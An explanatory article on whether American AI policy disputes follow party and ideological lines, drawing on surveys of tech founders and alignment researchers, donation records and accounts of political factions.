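# Is the fight over AI a left–right fight? Party, ideology and AI policy in Silicon Valley and the United States

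## The claim that AI politics follows the left–right divide

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of American politics after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then politicians, companies and activists have argued over how fast firms should develop AI, which rules should bind them, whether Congress or the states should write those rules, and who should pay for the data centers that AI runs on. A common view is that these arguments are part of an existing culture war, in which people who want to build AI quickly and with few rules are on the right, with Donald Trump and the Republican Party, and people who want to slow or regulate it are on the left, with the Democrats. Others think the issue divides each party internally.

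JD Vance, the Republican vice president, gave a blunt version of the culture-war account at a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas on May 28, 2025. According to eWeek's *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist*, Vance repeated a saying that cryptocurrency is a conservative technology and AI a left-leaning or "communist" one, which he said may be an oversimplification but had truth in it. He said that smart right-wingers in tech go into crypto, while "very smart Left-wing people in tech tend to be attracted to AI". UnHerd (2025) traced the idea to how the two technologies work, explaining that cryptocurrency attempts to bypass central banks, whereas AI depends on enormous central stores of data.

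A year later the economist Arnold Kling took the opposite view in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*. He wrote that hostility to AI was joining the "Omnicause" of the Democratic left, alongside opposition to Trump, to the immigration agency ICE and to Israel, and predicted that the 2028 Democratic convention would boo anyone who spoke up for AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) give a more cautious, academic version in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They studied AI laws that American states passed between 2019 and 2022, and argue that the parties could cooperate in those years because neither owned the issue yet. Cooperation has since become harder, as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties had long ago taken sides.

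Vance puts the builders of AI on the left, and Kling puts its opponents there. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes a post in which Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, complained that the interesting energy in discussions of humanity's long-range future was all "concentrated on the right". These claims don't strictly contradict one another, because Vance was talking about engineers, Kling about activists and voters, and Achiam about people who debate the far future. But summarizing them by saying that AI "is a left–right issue" would explain very little.

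### Absorption or a new split

Kling argues that AI will become another issue in the existing party divide. Kling thinks the only people who care much about AI are the college-educated core of the Democratic Party, who care because AI makes it harder to say what a degree is worth. They attack AI, and the Democratic left adds opposition to AI to its causes. There is no large group of Republicans with equally strong feelings about AI, for or against, to counter them.

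Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion in *AI & Jobs* by looking at party strategy. Democrats can accuse Republicans of having sold out workers to big tech. Many Republicans also dislike coastal billionaires, but if the party turned against AI, it would break the alliance between technology investors and Trump's movement. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on who the public expects to win and lose from AI. They surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians, whose expectations tended to follow existing political divides, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* that where polarization goes next will probably depend on unpredictable events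 and on which partisans take advantage of them.

The political scientist Kyle Saunders gives the clearest version of the rival view in a chart in *AIPolitics 18*, published in May 2026. The horizontal axis runs from redistribution on the left to free markets on the right, and the vertical axis runs from socially liberal at the top to socially conservative at the bottom. Saunders draws the line that best separates Democrats from Republicans. In 1960 the line was nearly vertical because the parties fought over economics, and a social conservative could vote Democratic without much strain. As race, religion and culture entered party politics, the line turned clockwise. By 2024 it was almost horizontal, with socially liberal, mostly college-educated "cosmopolitans" above it and "populists" below.

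AI adds a second line, at right angles to the first. It gives four groups, which Saunders fills with names:

| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden; senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders; labor unions | LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; California governor Gavin Newsom; Representative Ritchie Torres |
| Republicans | Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn; Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist | Investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel; Trump's AI adviser David Sacks; JD Vance; Elon Musk |

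Saunders presents the angles as a way of thinking rather than a measurement, and invites readers to dispute the placements. The chart's AI line is vertical, as the party line was in 1960. Taken literally, this means that the dispute over AI is an old-fashioned economic one between left and right, and that it crosses the parties only because economics no longer divides them so cleanly. Saunders also finds that Anthropic, an AI company that builds some of the most capable models and also asks for safety rules, does not fit naturally into any of the four groups. That combination is common, and it is hard to place on either side of a line between "for" and "against".

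In response to Kling, Saunders narrowed the claim in a second essay, *AIPolitics 19*. Saunders now agrees that the parties are absorbing AI among ordinary voters, much as they absorbed trade and immigration, and argues that only elites (donors, staffers and policy specialists) split over AI across party lines. Hoffman and Sanders, for example, vote for the same party but disagree sharply about AI. Saunders also names two developments that could spread this split to voters. One is a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI, a threshold taken from the political scientist Andy Hall. The other is a spreading revolt against data centers. If either happens and voters still haven't sorted themselves by their views on AI within an election or two, Saunders would concede that the split was only ever "a donor-class spat".

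Both writers assumed that most voters were focused on other issues, an assumption that was soon outdated. Kate Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Political journalists had spent the year describing splits inside the parties. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) set Sanders against Pennsylvania's Democratic governor Josh Shapiro and Bannon against Trump, and Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) told readers in August not to expect clear Republican-versus-Democratic platforms before the elections.

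### The camps

Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, counts six factions in American AI politics. Most of them differ over what they fear. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier suggests listening to how each camp describes the dangers of AI: one talks about safety, another about ethics, and others about security or economics.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) places them at one of the two poles of Silicon Valley opinion and says they consider the safety worries overhyped. They fear that delay would postpone or prevent cures and wealth.

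The tech right is an alliance of technology investors and executives who back Trump or the Republicans and oppose most regulation of AI. It overlaps with the accelerationists, who are defined by a belief about how fast AI should develop. In Gage's summary, members of the tech right expect abundance from AI, think that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and want one federal law to override state laws. Leicht writes in *The Devil You Know* that they bring Trump expertise, business ties, economic credibility and some campaign money, but lack a bloc of voters such as the Christian right can deliver. A Democrat can be an accelerationist but not a member of the tech right, a difference people often miss when they talk about "the accelerationist right".

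AI safety advocates fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. They want binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and Gage notes that they want the issue to be bipartisan. Much of their early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, leading effective altruists had come by 2019 to rank rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was skeptical at first, and in 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group.

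AI ethics advocates care about harm AI does now, such as discrimination by hiring software, police surveillance or the treatment of workers. They want companies and agencies to open their systems to inspection and answer for the results. Many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Gage credits them with influence but found no campaign spending by them in 2026.

Populists see AI mainly as a transfer of power to large companies and the rich. For those on the left, in Gage's words, the problem is "who controls AI, not the technology". Sanders and the unions worry first about lost jobs, and Khan and Warren about monopoly. On the right, Bannon and Hawley start from distrust of Silicon Valley's elite, and Blackburn from concern for children's safety online. Saunders observes that the two wings agree far more on who is to blame than on what to do about it. Gage's last faction, the pragmatists,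 works on the text of bills and stays out of campaigns.

### What "left" and "right" leave open

In American usage, left and right roughly mean the Democratic and Republican coalitions. These labels combine positions on at least three separate questions: how much the government should redistribute, how tightly it should regulate business, and what it should do about social issues such as abortion or immigration. Someone might favor high taxes on the rich and generous public health care, support abortion rights, and think the government should leave software companies alone. This person is on the left on redistribution and social issues but on the right on regulation. They almost certainly vote Democratic, yet they may agree with Marc Andreessen about every AI bill in Congress. How common such people are is a factual question, and it is important in Silicon Valley.

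Opinions about AI also combine views on what the technology can do with views on how to regulate it. Someone who expects great things from AI may want strict rules for that reason, while someone who thinks chatbots are mostly hype may see little to regulate. The labels "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" don't capture these differences, and neither does a poll that asks only whether people feel excited or concerned.

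### How earlier technology issues divided Congress

Political alignments on technology in Washington have changed several times. Bruce Mehlman, a former official in George W. Bush's administration, and Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, trace the changes since 1994 in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (2024), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. They write that at first large majorities of both parties admired internet companies, and the fights over immigration, taxes and intellectual property set the new economy against the old. The issues then became partisan. The left wanted rules for privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike), while the right wanted less interference with speech and enterprise. In a third phase, populists in both parties turned on the big platforms.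 The Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar worked with the Republican Josh Hawley on antitrust, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal worked with the Republican Marsha Blackburn on children's online safety.

They argue that AI opened a fourth phase, between "AI regulation optimists", who trust the government to manage the risks, and "AI regulation skeptics", who expect rules to stifle startups and protect incumbents. Their best example is a British parliamentary report on large language models, which warned that big companies might capture their regulators and cited both Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, a center of the anti-monopoly left, in support. In Congress, Klobuchar introduced an AI accountability bill with the Republican John Thune, who had not supported her antitrust bills. The Democratic senator Michael Bennet proposed a new federal agency for AI when OpenAI's chief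 executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's president Brad Smith were suggesting similar ideas. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren preferred to strengthen existing agencies.

Perault's employer is a party to this dispute, and the division into optimists and skeptics suits it, because an investor who opposes regulation looks better next to anti-monopoly campaigners than next to other investors. The article also appeared in May 2024, before Trump returned to office and before most AI bills had reached a vote, so its fourth phase was a forecast. The earlier phases are better supported, and they count against any theory that technology policy has a natural partisan alignment. Within thirty years, technology policy went from bipartisan to partisan, and then became a shared concern of populists in both parties.

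### Four claims in one

People who call AI a left–right issue usually mean one of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People on the two sides of the AI debate belong to opposite parties. Registrations, donations and surveys would support this if they showed accelerationists to be mostly Republicans and safety advocates mostly Democrats. If both camps lean the same way, or each contains plenty of both, the claim fails. The comparison between the camps is what matters. Where nearly everybody in an industry gives to Democrats, the news that safety researchers do so too is worth nothing. It also matters whether one counts people or dollars, since a few billionaires can turn the money around while the workforce stays put.

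2. Party predicts what voters think about AI. The usual measure is the partisan gap, the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who hold it. A wide gap that points the same way in differently worded polls, and that persists among people of the same age and education, would count in favor. A gap of a few points would count against, and so would one that changes sign when the White House changes hands, since that would suggest that voters were judging the president. Size needs care too. If 70 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans want stricter rules, the gap is 10 points, and majorities of both parties still want the same thing.

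3. Legislators vote on AI by party. Here the evidence is the roll call, the recorded vote that shows how each member voted. Most Democrats on one side and most Republicans on the other, bill after bill and in more than one state, would establish the claim; unanimous votes and mixed coalitions would undermine it. A single vote proves little, because the subject of the bill can decide the outcome. Jacobson and colleagues list four "partisan triggers": how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against, and which established policy area the bill falls into. In 2021 Colorado's legislators split on straight party lines over discrimination by insurers' algorithms. The next year they put limits on facial recognition, and some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted yes. Large packages are another trap, since a vote on a budget with an AI clause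 in it is mostly a vote on the budget.

4. Participants describe their opponents in culture-war terms. Speeches, posts and official documents that call the other side "woke" or "communist" would bear this out, above all when they come from people with power and when both sides do it. Arguments about electricity prices, lost jobs or competition with China would not, even when they are plainly partisan. In August 2026, for instance, a White House official told Axios that Democrats "want to stifle innovation". That is an attack on a party, but on economic grounds.

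Any of the four can occur without the others. Vance's joke about communism, for example, is good evidence of culture-war talk but poor evidence of how AI engineers vote. The four may also cause one another, and political scientists disagree about whether party leaders or voters move first. In Edward Carmines and James Stimson's account of race in American politics, party leaders took up positions after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders, with Alan Abramowitz, has argued since 1998 that much of the movement came from voters finding the party that already matched their views. If Carmines and Stimson's pattern holds for AI, the rhetoric and party-line votes should appear before the gap in the polls. If voters are sorting themselves, their opinions on AI should follow their existing views on jobs, business and regulation, regardless of what their leaders say.

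## How technology founders and workers vote, give and think

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) found that most founders of technology companies in 2017 wanted the government to tax the rich for social programs but not to regulate business tightly. Only a minority of Americans in each party hold both views. The survey shows that a person in the industry can dislike regulation without voting Republican. It also gives a baseline for judging how far the industry moved in 2024, when several of its richest members backed Donald Trump.

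### The 2017 survey of founders

Political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and journalist Gregory Ferenstein drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and the people who run them. They tested questions on small groups and registered their hypotheses before surveying a new group of 4,245 founders and chief executives. Of these, 691 (16 percent) replied, nearly all in the last week of February 2017. The analysis excludes 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most respondents were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion in investment.

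In the same week, the researchers asked the same questions of 1,152 party donors, deliberately oversampling the largest givers, and 1,636 members of the public. They needed these comparison groups to tell whether the founders answered like rich people, like Democrats or like neither.

The list of founders dates from 2013, before OpenAI existed, and the sample includes too few founders whose companies had closed. Liberals may also have been more willing to reply. But weighting the answers to match the full list did not change the results, and donation records show the same Democratic lean.

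The policy questions form four scales, each running from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). The redistribution scale covers universal healthcare, taxes on high incomes and spending on the poor. The regulation scale includes questions on whether the government should regulate Uber like taxis, treat gig workers like regular employees and make it easier to fire people. It also covers drones, self-driving cars and internet companies. The social scale covers same-sex marriage, abortion, gun control and the death penalty. The scale the researchers call globalism covers trade, immigration and attention to problems overseas.

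The founders were overwhelmingly Democratic. In 2016, 75.2 percent supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8 percent supported Trump. The founders resembled Democratic donors on redistribution and social issues, and those donors were the only group more liberal than them on globalism. Among the founders, 96 percent supported same-sex marriage, 83 percent backed higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82 percent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes.

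The founders were more conservative on regulation than Republican voters, and very close to Republican donors. Eighty-two percent said it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier, while majorities of Democratic donors and voters wanted to make it harder. Seventy-four percent of the founders wanted labor unions to lose influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors and 33 percent of Democratic voters.

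The researchers also asked people to choose among four statements that combined a view on regulating business tightly with a view on taxing the wealthy to fund social programs:

| | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
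| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Few of the founders accepted libertarian philosophy, although commentators often call Silicon Valley libertarian. Only 23.5 percent said they would like to live in a society where the government provides nothing but defense and police, compared with 68.4 percent of Republican donors. Interviewed for *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (Gelfand 2020), Malhotra summed up their outlook as "Let the markets operate how they should and redistribute income after the fact." The founders also preferred to have private organizations rather than government agencies run publicly funded programs, about as strongly as Republican voters did. Writing for Brookings, Ferenstein gave the example of charter schools, many of which are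 public but have no teachers' union.

The comparison with Republican donors holds for the regulation scale as a whole but not for every question about regulation. When asked whether government regulation of business does more harm than good, founders averaged 2.61 on a four-point scale of agreement, about the same as ordinary Democrats (2.58). Democratic donors averaged 1.67. Founders differed most from ordinary Democrats on firing, unions and prices, where regulation most directly affects employers and sellers.

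### Values or self-interest

Broockman and colleagues asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to charge more on a holiday. Among founders, 93 percent approved of Uber's pricing and 96 percent approved of the florists' pricing. Among the public, 43 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans thought Uber's practice was fair, and majorities of both parties called the florists' practice unfair. Software founders earn nothing when florists raise prices, so their answers suggest that their opposition to regulation reflects a general belief about markets and not simply the money regulation costs them.

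Another experiment varied the wording of the statement that regulation does more harm than good. The founders' agreement rose by 0.28 points on the four-point scale when the statement named the technology industry instead of business in general, and fell by 0.50 points when it named finance. Democrats generally were indulgent towards the technology industry in 2017, so the founders' answers may not be special pleading. Agreement among Democratic donors, who had much less at stake, rose by 0.46 points when the statement named technology.

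The researchers also asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three technology areas (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale from 0 for an increase to 1 for a decrease, founders scored 0.083 higher than Democratic donors and voters on the non-technology areas, meaning they were less supportive of increasing regulation. The gap was barely larger for the technology areas.

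Founders were less eager than other Democrats for new rules on drones, self-driving cars and internet data, but on average they still leaned towards more rules. The regression puts the average founder at about 0.35 on these issues, where 0.5 would mean leaving the rules as they were. The survey had no question on AI as such, and these were the closest topics it covered.

The researchers surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders, to see whether people hold such views before they enter the industry. Among computer science majors, 57 percent chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 percent of biology majors. The computer science students also shared the founders' tolerance of high prices at busy times. But their views on unions resembled those of other Democrats, so the founders' views on unions may come from employing people.

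Together, the tests are strong evidence against the idea that founders oppose rules only when their own industry would have to obey them. They are weaker evidence against self-interest more broadly, because founders in any industry benefit from being able to fire people easily, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. Broockman told Gelfand that at least some of the founders' views surely came from self-interest.

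### Ordinary technology workers

Founders are a small part of an industry that employs hundreds of thousands of people in Silicon Valley alone. *Liberal and anti-establishment*, by the political scientist Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, compares American tech workers with employees in other sectors. In an interview for the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling said that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no sector was more anti-establishment. He counts support for economic redistribution, environmentalism and social equality as liberal views. Anti-establishment views include rejecting the mainstream media and criticizing the two-party system, and people on the right can hold them too.

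Selling and Strimling attribute this profile to the profession rather than the firms. If so, a programmer at a bank should fit it better than an accountant at Google. They also found that technology had the fourth-largest ideological gap between leaders and employees among eighteen sectors. Its leaders were generally less conservative than leaders elsewhere, but its employees were so far to the left that the gap was still wide.

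Only part of this holds outside the United States. In *Let that sink in*, which used two international surveys, Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that tech workers abroad tended to share American tech workers' cultural liberalism, but not their economic views or distrust of the establishment. Software developers held more extreme views than other people in the industry. Be'ery and Epstein (2025), in *The high-tech elite?*, also found liberal values among European tech workers, but not enough to make them a wholly distinct or uniform group. Technical work seems to go with social liberalism in many countries, while the left-wing economics may come more from American politics, where someone who supports abortion rights usually joins a party that also wants higher taxes on the rich.

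Geography may also help explain how tech workers give. *Political contributions by American inventors* (Short, 2024) matched patents to campaign donations and followed 30,603 inventors from 1980 to 2014. Inventors in computing gave heavily to Democrats, while those in agriculture and resource extraction gave heavily to Republicans. The inventors who gave to Democrats were about as liberal as other Democratic donors of the same sex who worked at the same firm and lived in the same congressional district. Short concludes that most of the change in inventors' giving came from underlying geographic trends. The profession may still matter, as Selling emphasizes, because an engineer's colleagues are often engineers too. Location also can't explain the founders' dislike of regulation, which Broockman and colleagues found even when they compared people living in the same areas.

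### What moved in 2024

In July 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Trump, as did Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Journalists soon wrote that Silicon Valley was moving right. Other founders and executives rallied behind Kamala Harris when she replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate that month, and Fortune (2024) contrasted their support with the recent talk of a rightward shift.

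The very rich made a large shift toward Republicans in their political giving. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) tracked donations by the 100 richest Americans, using records from OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan group that follows campaign money. They gave over $1 billion to federal campaigns in 2024, and more than 80 percent of it went to Republicans. Fortune (2026) cites a share of 70 percent, from a count of the top 100 billionaire families.

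Most of these people did not make their fortunes in AI, and many did not make them in technology. The Post's closest figure for the industry combines technology with finance. Billionaires from the two industries gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, and about $509 million more to Republicans in 2024. Musk alone spent $294 million on Republicans in federal and state elections. If the $509 million includes that money, the rest of the group favored Republicans by about $215 million, still a swing of about $400 million since 2020. These totals don't show how much of that swing came from Wall Street.

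Employees kept giving to Democrats. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* reported that contributions to Harris from workers at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft exceeded those to Trump. In OpenSecrets' figures, which include owners and close relatives as well as employees, donors linked to Alphabet had given Harris $2.16 million by September 2024, nearly forty times what they gave Trump. The ratio was about nine to one at Amazon and twelve to one at Microsoft. Meta's employees had given $835,000 to Harris and $25,000 to Trump, according to ThePrint. Semafor's *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics* found that staff donations went overwhelmingly to Democrats even at Musk's companies.

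Tech workers and other Silicon Valley donors show only slight signs of moving to the right. The Information's *Follow the Money* reported in October 2022 that employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta were giving a somewhat larger share of their political donations to conservatives than in the two previous elections. In June, the Los Angeles Times (2024) found that about 3 percent of Silicon Valley donors who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following cycle. That count came a month before Andreessen endorsed Trump, so it could have missed people who switched later. Over the whole 2024 cycle, though, about 80 percent of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Political Wire (2025).

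Donors are a self-selected minority, and an engineer who liked Trump might well have hesitated to make a public donation. Votes are secret and include people who never give money. Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, voted 68 to 28 percent for Harris. Riccardi (2025) points out in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that the county swung 8 points towards Trump, the same as California as a whole. If the industry had turned right for reasons of its own, its home county should have swung further than the rest of the state.

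Trump's vote total in Santa Clara County fell from 214,612 in 2020 to 210,924 in 2024, while the Democratic total fell by about 107,000, according to City-Stats' *Santa Clara County, CA*. The Rogue Valley Times' *In Kamala Harris' home county, 1 in 5 Biden voters disappeared* (2024) reports that Democrats lost 389,000 votes across five Bay Area counties. The simplest reading is that many Democrats did not vote, but vote totals don't track individuals. Some Biden voters may have switched to Trump while some of Trump's earlier voters moved away or stayed home.

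County returns also include many people with no connection to technology. *Silicon Valley's shift from blue to red is a mirage* (Markoff and Siegel, 2025) adds up the results in seven of the Valley's most affluent cities, including Palo Alto and Atherton. Harris won 76.2 percent there and Trump 20.1 percent, so these cities were more Democratic than the county around them. Lenny Siegel is a liberal activist and former mayor of Mountain View, and the article is an argument against Andreessen, but the vote counts are public record. They suggest that the move to Trump was narrow even among the well-off.

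Technology companies' actions in 2025, however, suggested a sharp turn to the right, even though most of their employees had not changed sides. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration, and the company dropped its diversity goals and its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, despite reported opposition from employees. Tech workers had been known for pushing their employers to the left, but the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* describes that culture as changing faster than anyone expected.

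### Hostility to regulation before the rightward turn

The move to the right is unlikely to be the general explanation for opposition to AI regulation, although many of the loudest opponents now support Trump. In the 2017 survey, about 79 percent of the founders chose one of the two statements against tight regulation, and 75 percent had supported Clinton. Even if every founder who had not supported Clinton opposed tight regulation, at least two-thirds of those who opposed it must have been Clinton supporters. Broockman and colleagues found the same difference from other Democrats when they looked only at founders who called themselves Democrats.

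Six years later, Malhotra (2023) wrote in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that technology leaders had spent the Obama years working inside the Democratic coalition to move its regulatory policy to the right, and that the administration had been fairly lax with them. In 2020 Malhotra had expected the party to keep moving right on regulation as it came to depend on technology leaders' money. Instead, the Biden administration sued Google over antitrust and was generally more hostile to the industry. Malhotra suspected that technology leaders were also growing more conservative on other issues, such as Covid restrictions and racial equity, but had no survey evidence for this.

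The economist Paul Krugman argues in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy* that technology leaders' hostility to regulation came before their change of party and helped to cause it. In his account, the Biden administration tried to treat technology as an ordinary industry, including by regulating AI, and many technology leaders were outraged enough to back Trump. Andreessen's own story fits this account. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes his recollection of standing outside the West Wing with colleagues after a meeting and agreeing, "Yep, we’re for Trump".

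Andreessen's account of his own political conversion deserves some suspicion. The Transnational Institute objects that it leaves out the influence of writers on the "neo-reactionary" right, whom Andreessen and his fellow investor Peter Thiel had publicly admired. McGillis (2026) also disputes that the break began with Biden.

Investors also had financial reasons to switch. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Horowitz was shocked by the Democrats' proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning increases in the value of shares the owner has not sold. Noah Smith argues in *Understanding the new Tech Right* (Noahpinion) that taxes and regulation mattered little to the industry while valuations were high, but a good deal more after the crash of 2022. Venture capital funds raised 60 percent less in 2023 than in 2022, according to The New York Review of Books.

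The tax complaint seems inconsistent with the 2017 results, in which large majorities of founders wanted higher taxes on the rich. Investors may never have shared the founders' views, as the survey did not sample them separately. A person can also favor a higher tax on income and still resent one on paper gains, which can fall due before a startup's shares are worth anything in cash. Opposition to AI rules was one grievance among several, and nobody has shown that it was decisive.

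The survey is also consistent with a weaker version of the inference. The founders were most conservative on labor, and they leaned towards more rules for self-driving cars and drones. Hostility to AI regulation could therefore have grown after 2017, and joining Trump's coalition could have hardened it. In the fall of 2024, Andreessen told a Stanford conference that oversight of AI would "kill innovation", a stronger position than the average founder had taken on new technology in 2017. Without a repeat of the survey, there is no way to tell how many founders moved with him.

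For most people in the industry, views on regulation don't reliably indicate which party they support. Those who moved to Trump are few, but they have far more money. Musk's $294 million was more than a hundred times what Alphabet's employees had given Harris by September 2024. Since Trump returned to office, the investors who backed him have also had an ally in the White House, David Sacks, who had helped raise money for the campaign.

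## The politics of AI safety researchers and AI company staff

People who work on AI safety, like most people in technology, mostly lean left. Unlike the founders surveyed in 2017, many of them want the government to regulate their own industry, and some spend large sums of their own money to bring that about. The first of the four claims is true only if they support a different party from the other people who build AI.

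### Two surveys from 2024

AE Studio is a company that does some research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. About 55 percent called themselves progressive to some extent, while four people, or about 3 percent, called themselves conservative (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Many of the rest wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped as "Other". In a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists outside alignment research, about 80 percent were progressive and two people were conservative.

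Nearly all the alignment researchers found the survey through a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. Regular readers of the forum were therefore far more likely to take part than, say, a university scientist who works on the same problems but doesn't follow the forum. AE Studio also promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 80 percent of the respondents had funding for their work, about 75 percent had done it for more than a year, and 18 percent said they led or helped to lead an organization, although one critic had expected the survey to attract mainly junior people with time to spare. Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

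Even so, a sample of 125 volunteers can't give a precise estimate. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, and this one was not random. The scarcity of conservatives is a more reliable finding than the 55 percent figure, because only a very large bias could hide a sizable conservative minority. Berg and colleagues thought this scarcity could become a problem as AI safety turned towards policy advocacy.

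More than 60 percent of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Of the personality and moral-value scores the researchers tested, how much a person valued liberty was the most informative for predicting their answer on a pause. Respondents generally gave tradition little weight and compassion a lot, but they varied widely on liberty. The group included almost no conservatives, yet its members still disagreed about whether to pause AI, and their attitudes to liberty may be part of the reason.

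In the 2024 edition of the effective altruism movement's regular survey, which 2,078 people took, 70 percent placed themselves on the left or center-left, 11.9 percent in the center and 4.5 percent on the right, while 7.3 percent chose "libertarian". Most respondents do not work on AI. Many are not American (the universities they most often named were Oxford and Cambridge), and a British respondent who identifies with the left is not expressing a view of the Democratic Party.

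The share who called themselves "left" fell between 2022 and 2024, while the center-left and center grew. About 40 percent fewer people took the survey in 2024, and one suggested explanation was that leftists had quit the movement after its scandals. The survey team checked this by following respondents who had logged in or given the same email address both times. Of the 228 on the left in 2022 who answered again, 154 were still there and 61 had moved to the center-left. Of the 292 who started on the center-left, 7 had moved to the left and 32 to the center.

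Leftists were about as likely as others to drop out of the data. The team could not trace 77 percent of them in 2024, compared with 73 percent of the center-left and 74 percent of the center. Losses were higher on the center-right (85 percent) and right (83 percent), but those groups started with only 61 and 18 people. Most of the change therefore seems to come from people changing how they describe themselves. Some of the fall in the left's share may also be a return to normal, because its 2022 share was above the trend of earlier surveys.

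Together, the two surveys make it very likely that conservatives are rare in AI safety. But neither included a comparison group of AI engineers who work on other things, so they can't show whether conservatives are rarer in safety than in the rest of AI.

### What executives and staff gave

Donation records cover the companies more broadly, because the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the names and employers of people who give more than $200. In the 2026 election cycle, AI staff gave most often to two Democrats running for Congress. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in Manhattan and lost the June primary. Scott Wiener, who led the push for SB 53, California's AI safety law, ran in San Francisco.

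Larger gifts went to political committees. Public First backs candidates of either party who favor AI safeguards, and Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance both supported Bores. On the other side, Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, funded by technology figures who oppose regulation, that supports AI-friendly candidates of both parties. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, compared personal gifts at three companies from January 2025 to June 2026:

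| Company | Gifts by a top executive | Main gifts by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First | $2.2 million to Public First (5 people); $790,000 to Dream NYC (1); $254,000 to Bores (45); $200,000 to Wiener (34) |
| OpenAI | President Greg Brockman and his wife Anna: $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance (2 people); $200,000 to Dream NYC (1); $93,000 to Wiener (17); $86,000 to Bores (16) |
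| Google DeepMind | None listed | $250,000 to Public First (1 person); $19,000 to Wiener (4) |

Anthropic's chief executive and the staff who gave were on the same side, while at OpenAI the Brockmans and the employees in the table were on opposite sides. The Brockmans gave more than eighty times as much as those employees combined. Leading the Future also spent $6 million against Bores, whom the employees supported. Transformer's *OpenAI*, a page of the publication's donation tracker, has an early snapshot of the filings that lists $12.5 million from Brockman to Leading the Future and about $104,000 from everyone else at the company. All but $500 of the $104,000 went to Bores and Wiener.

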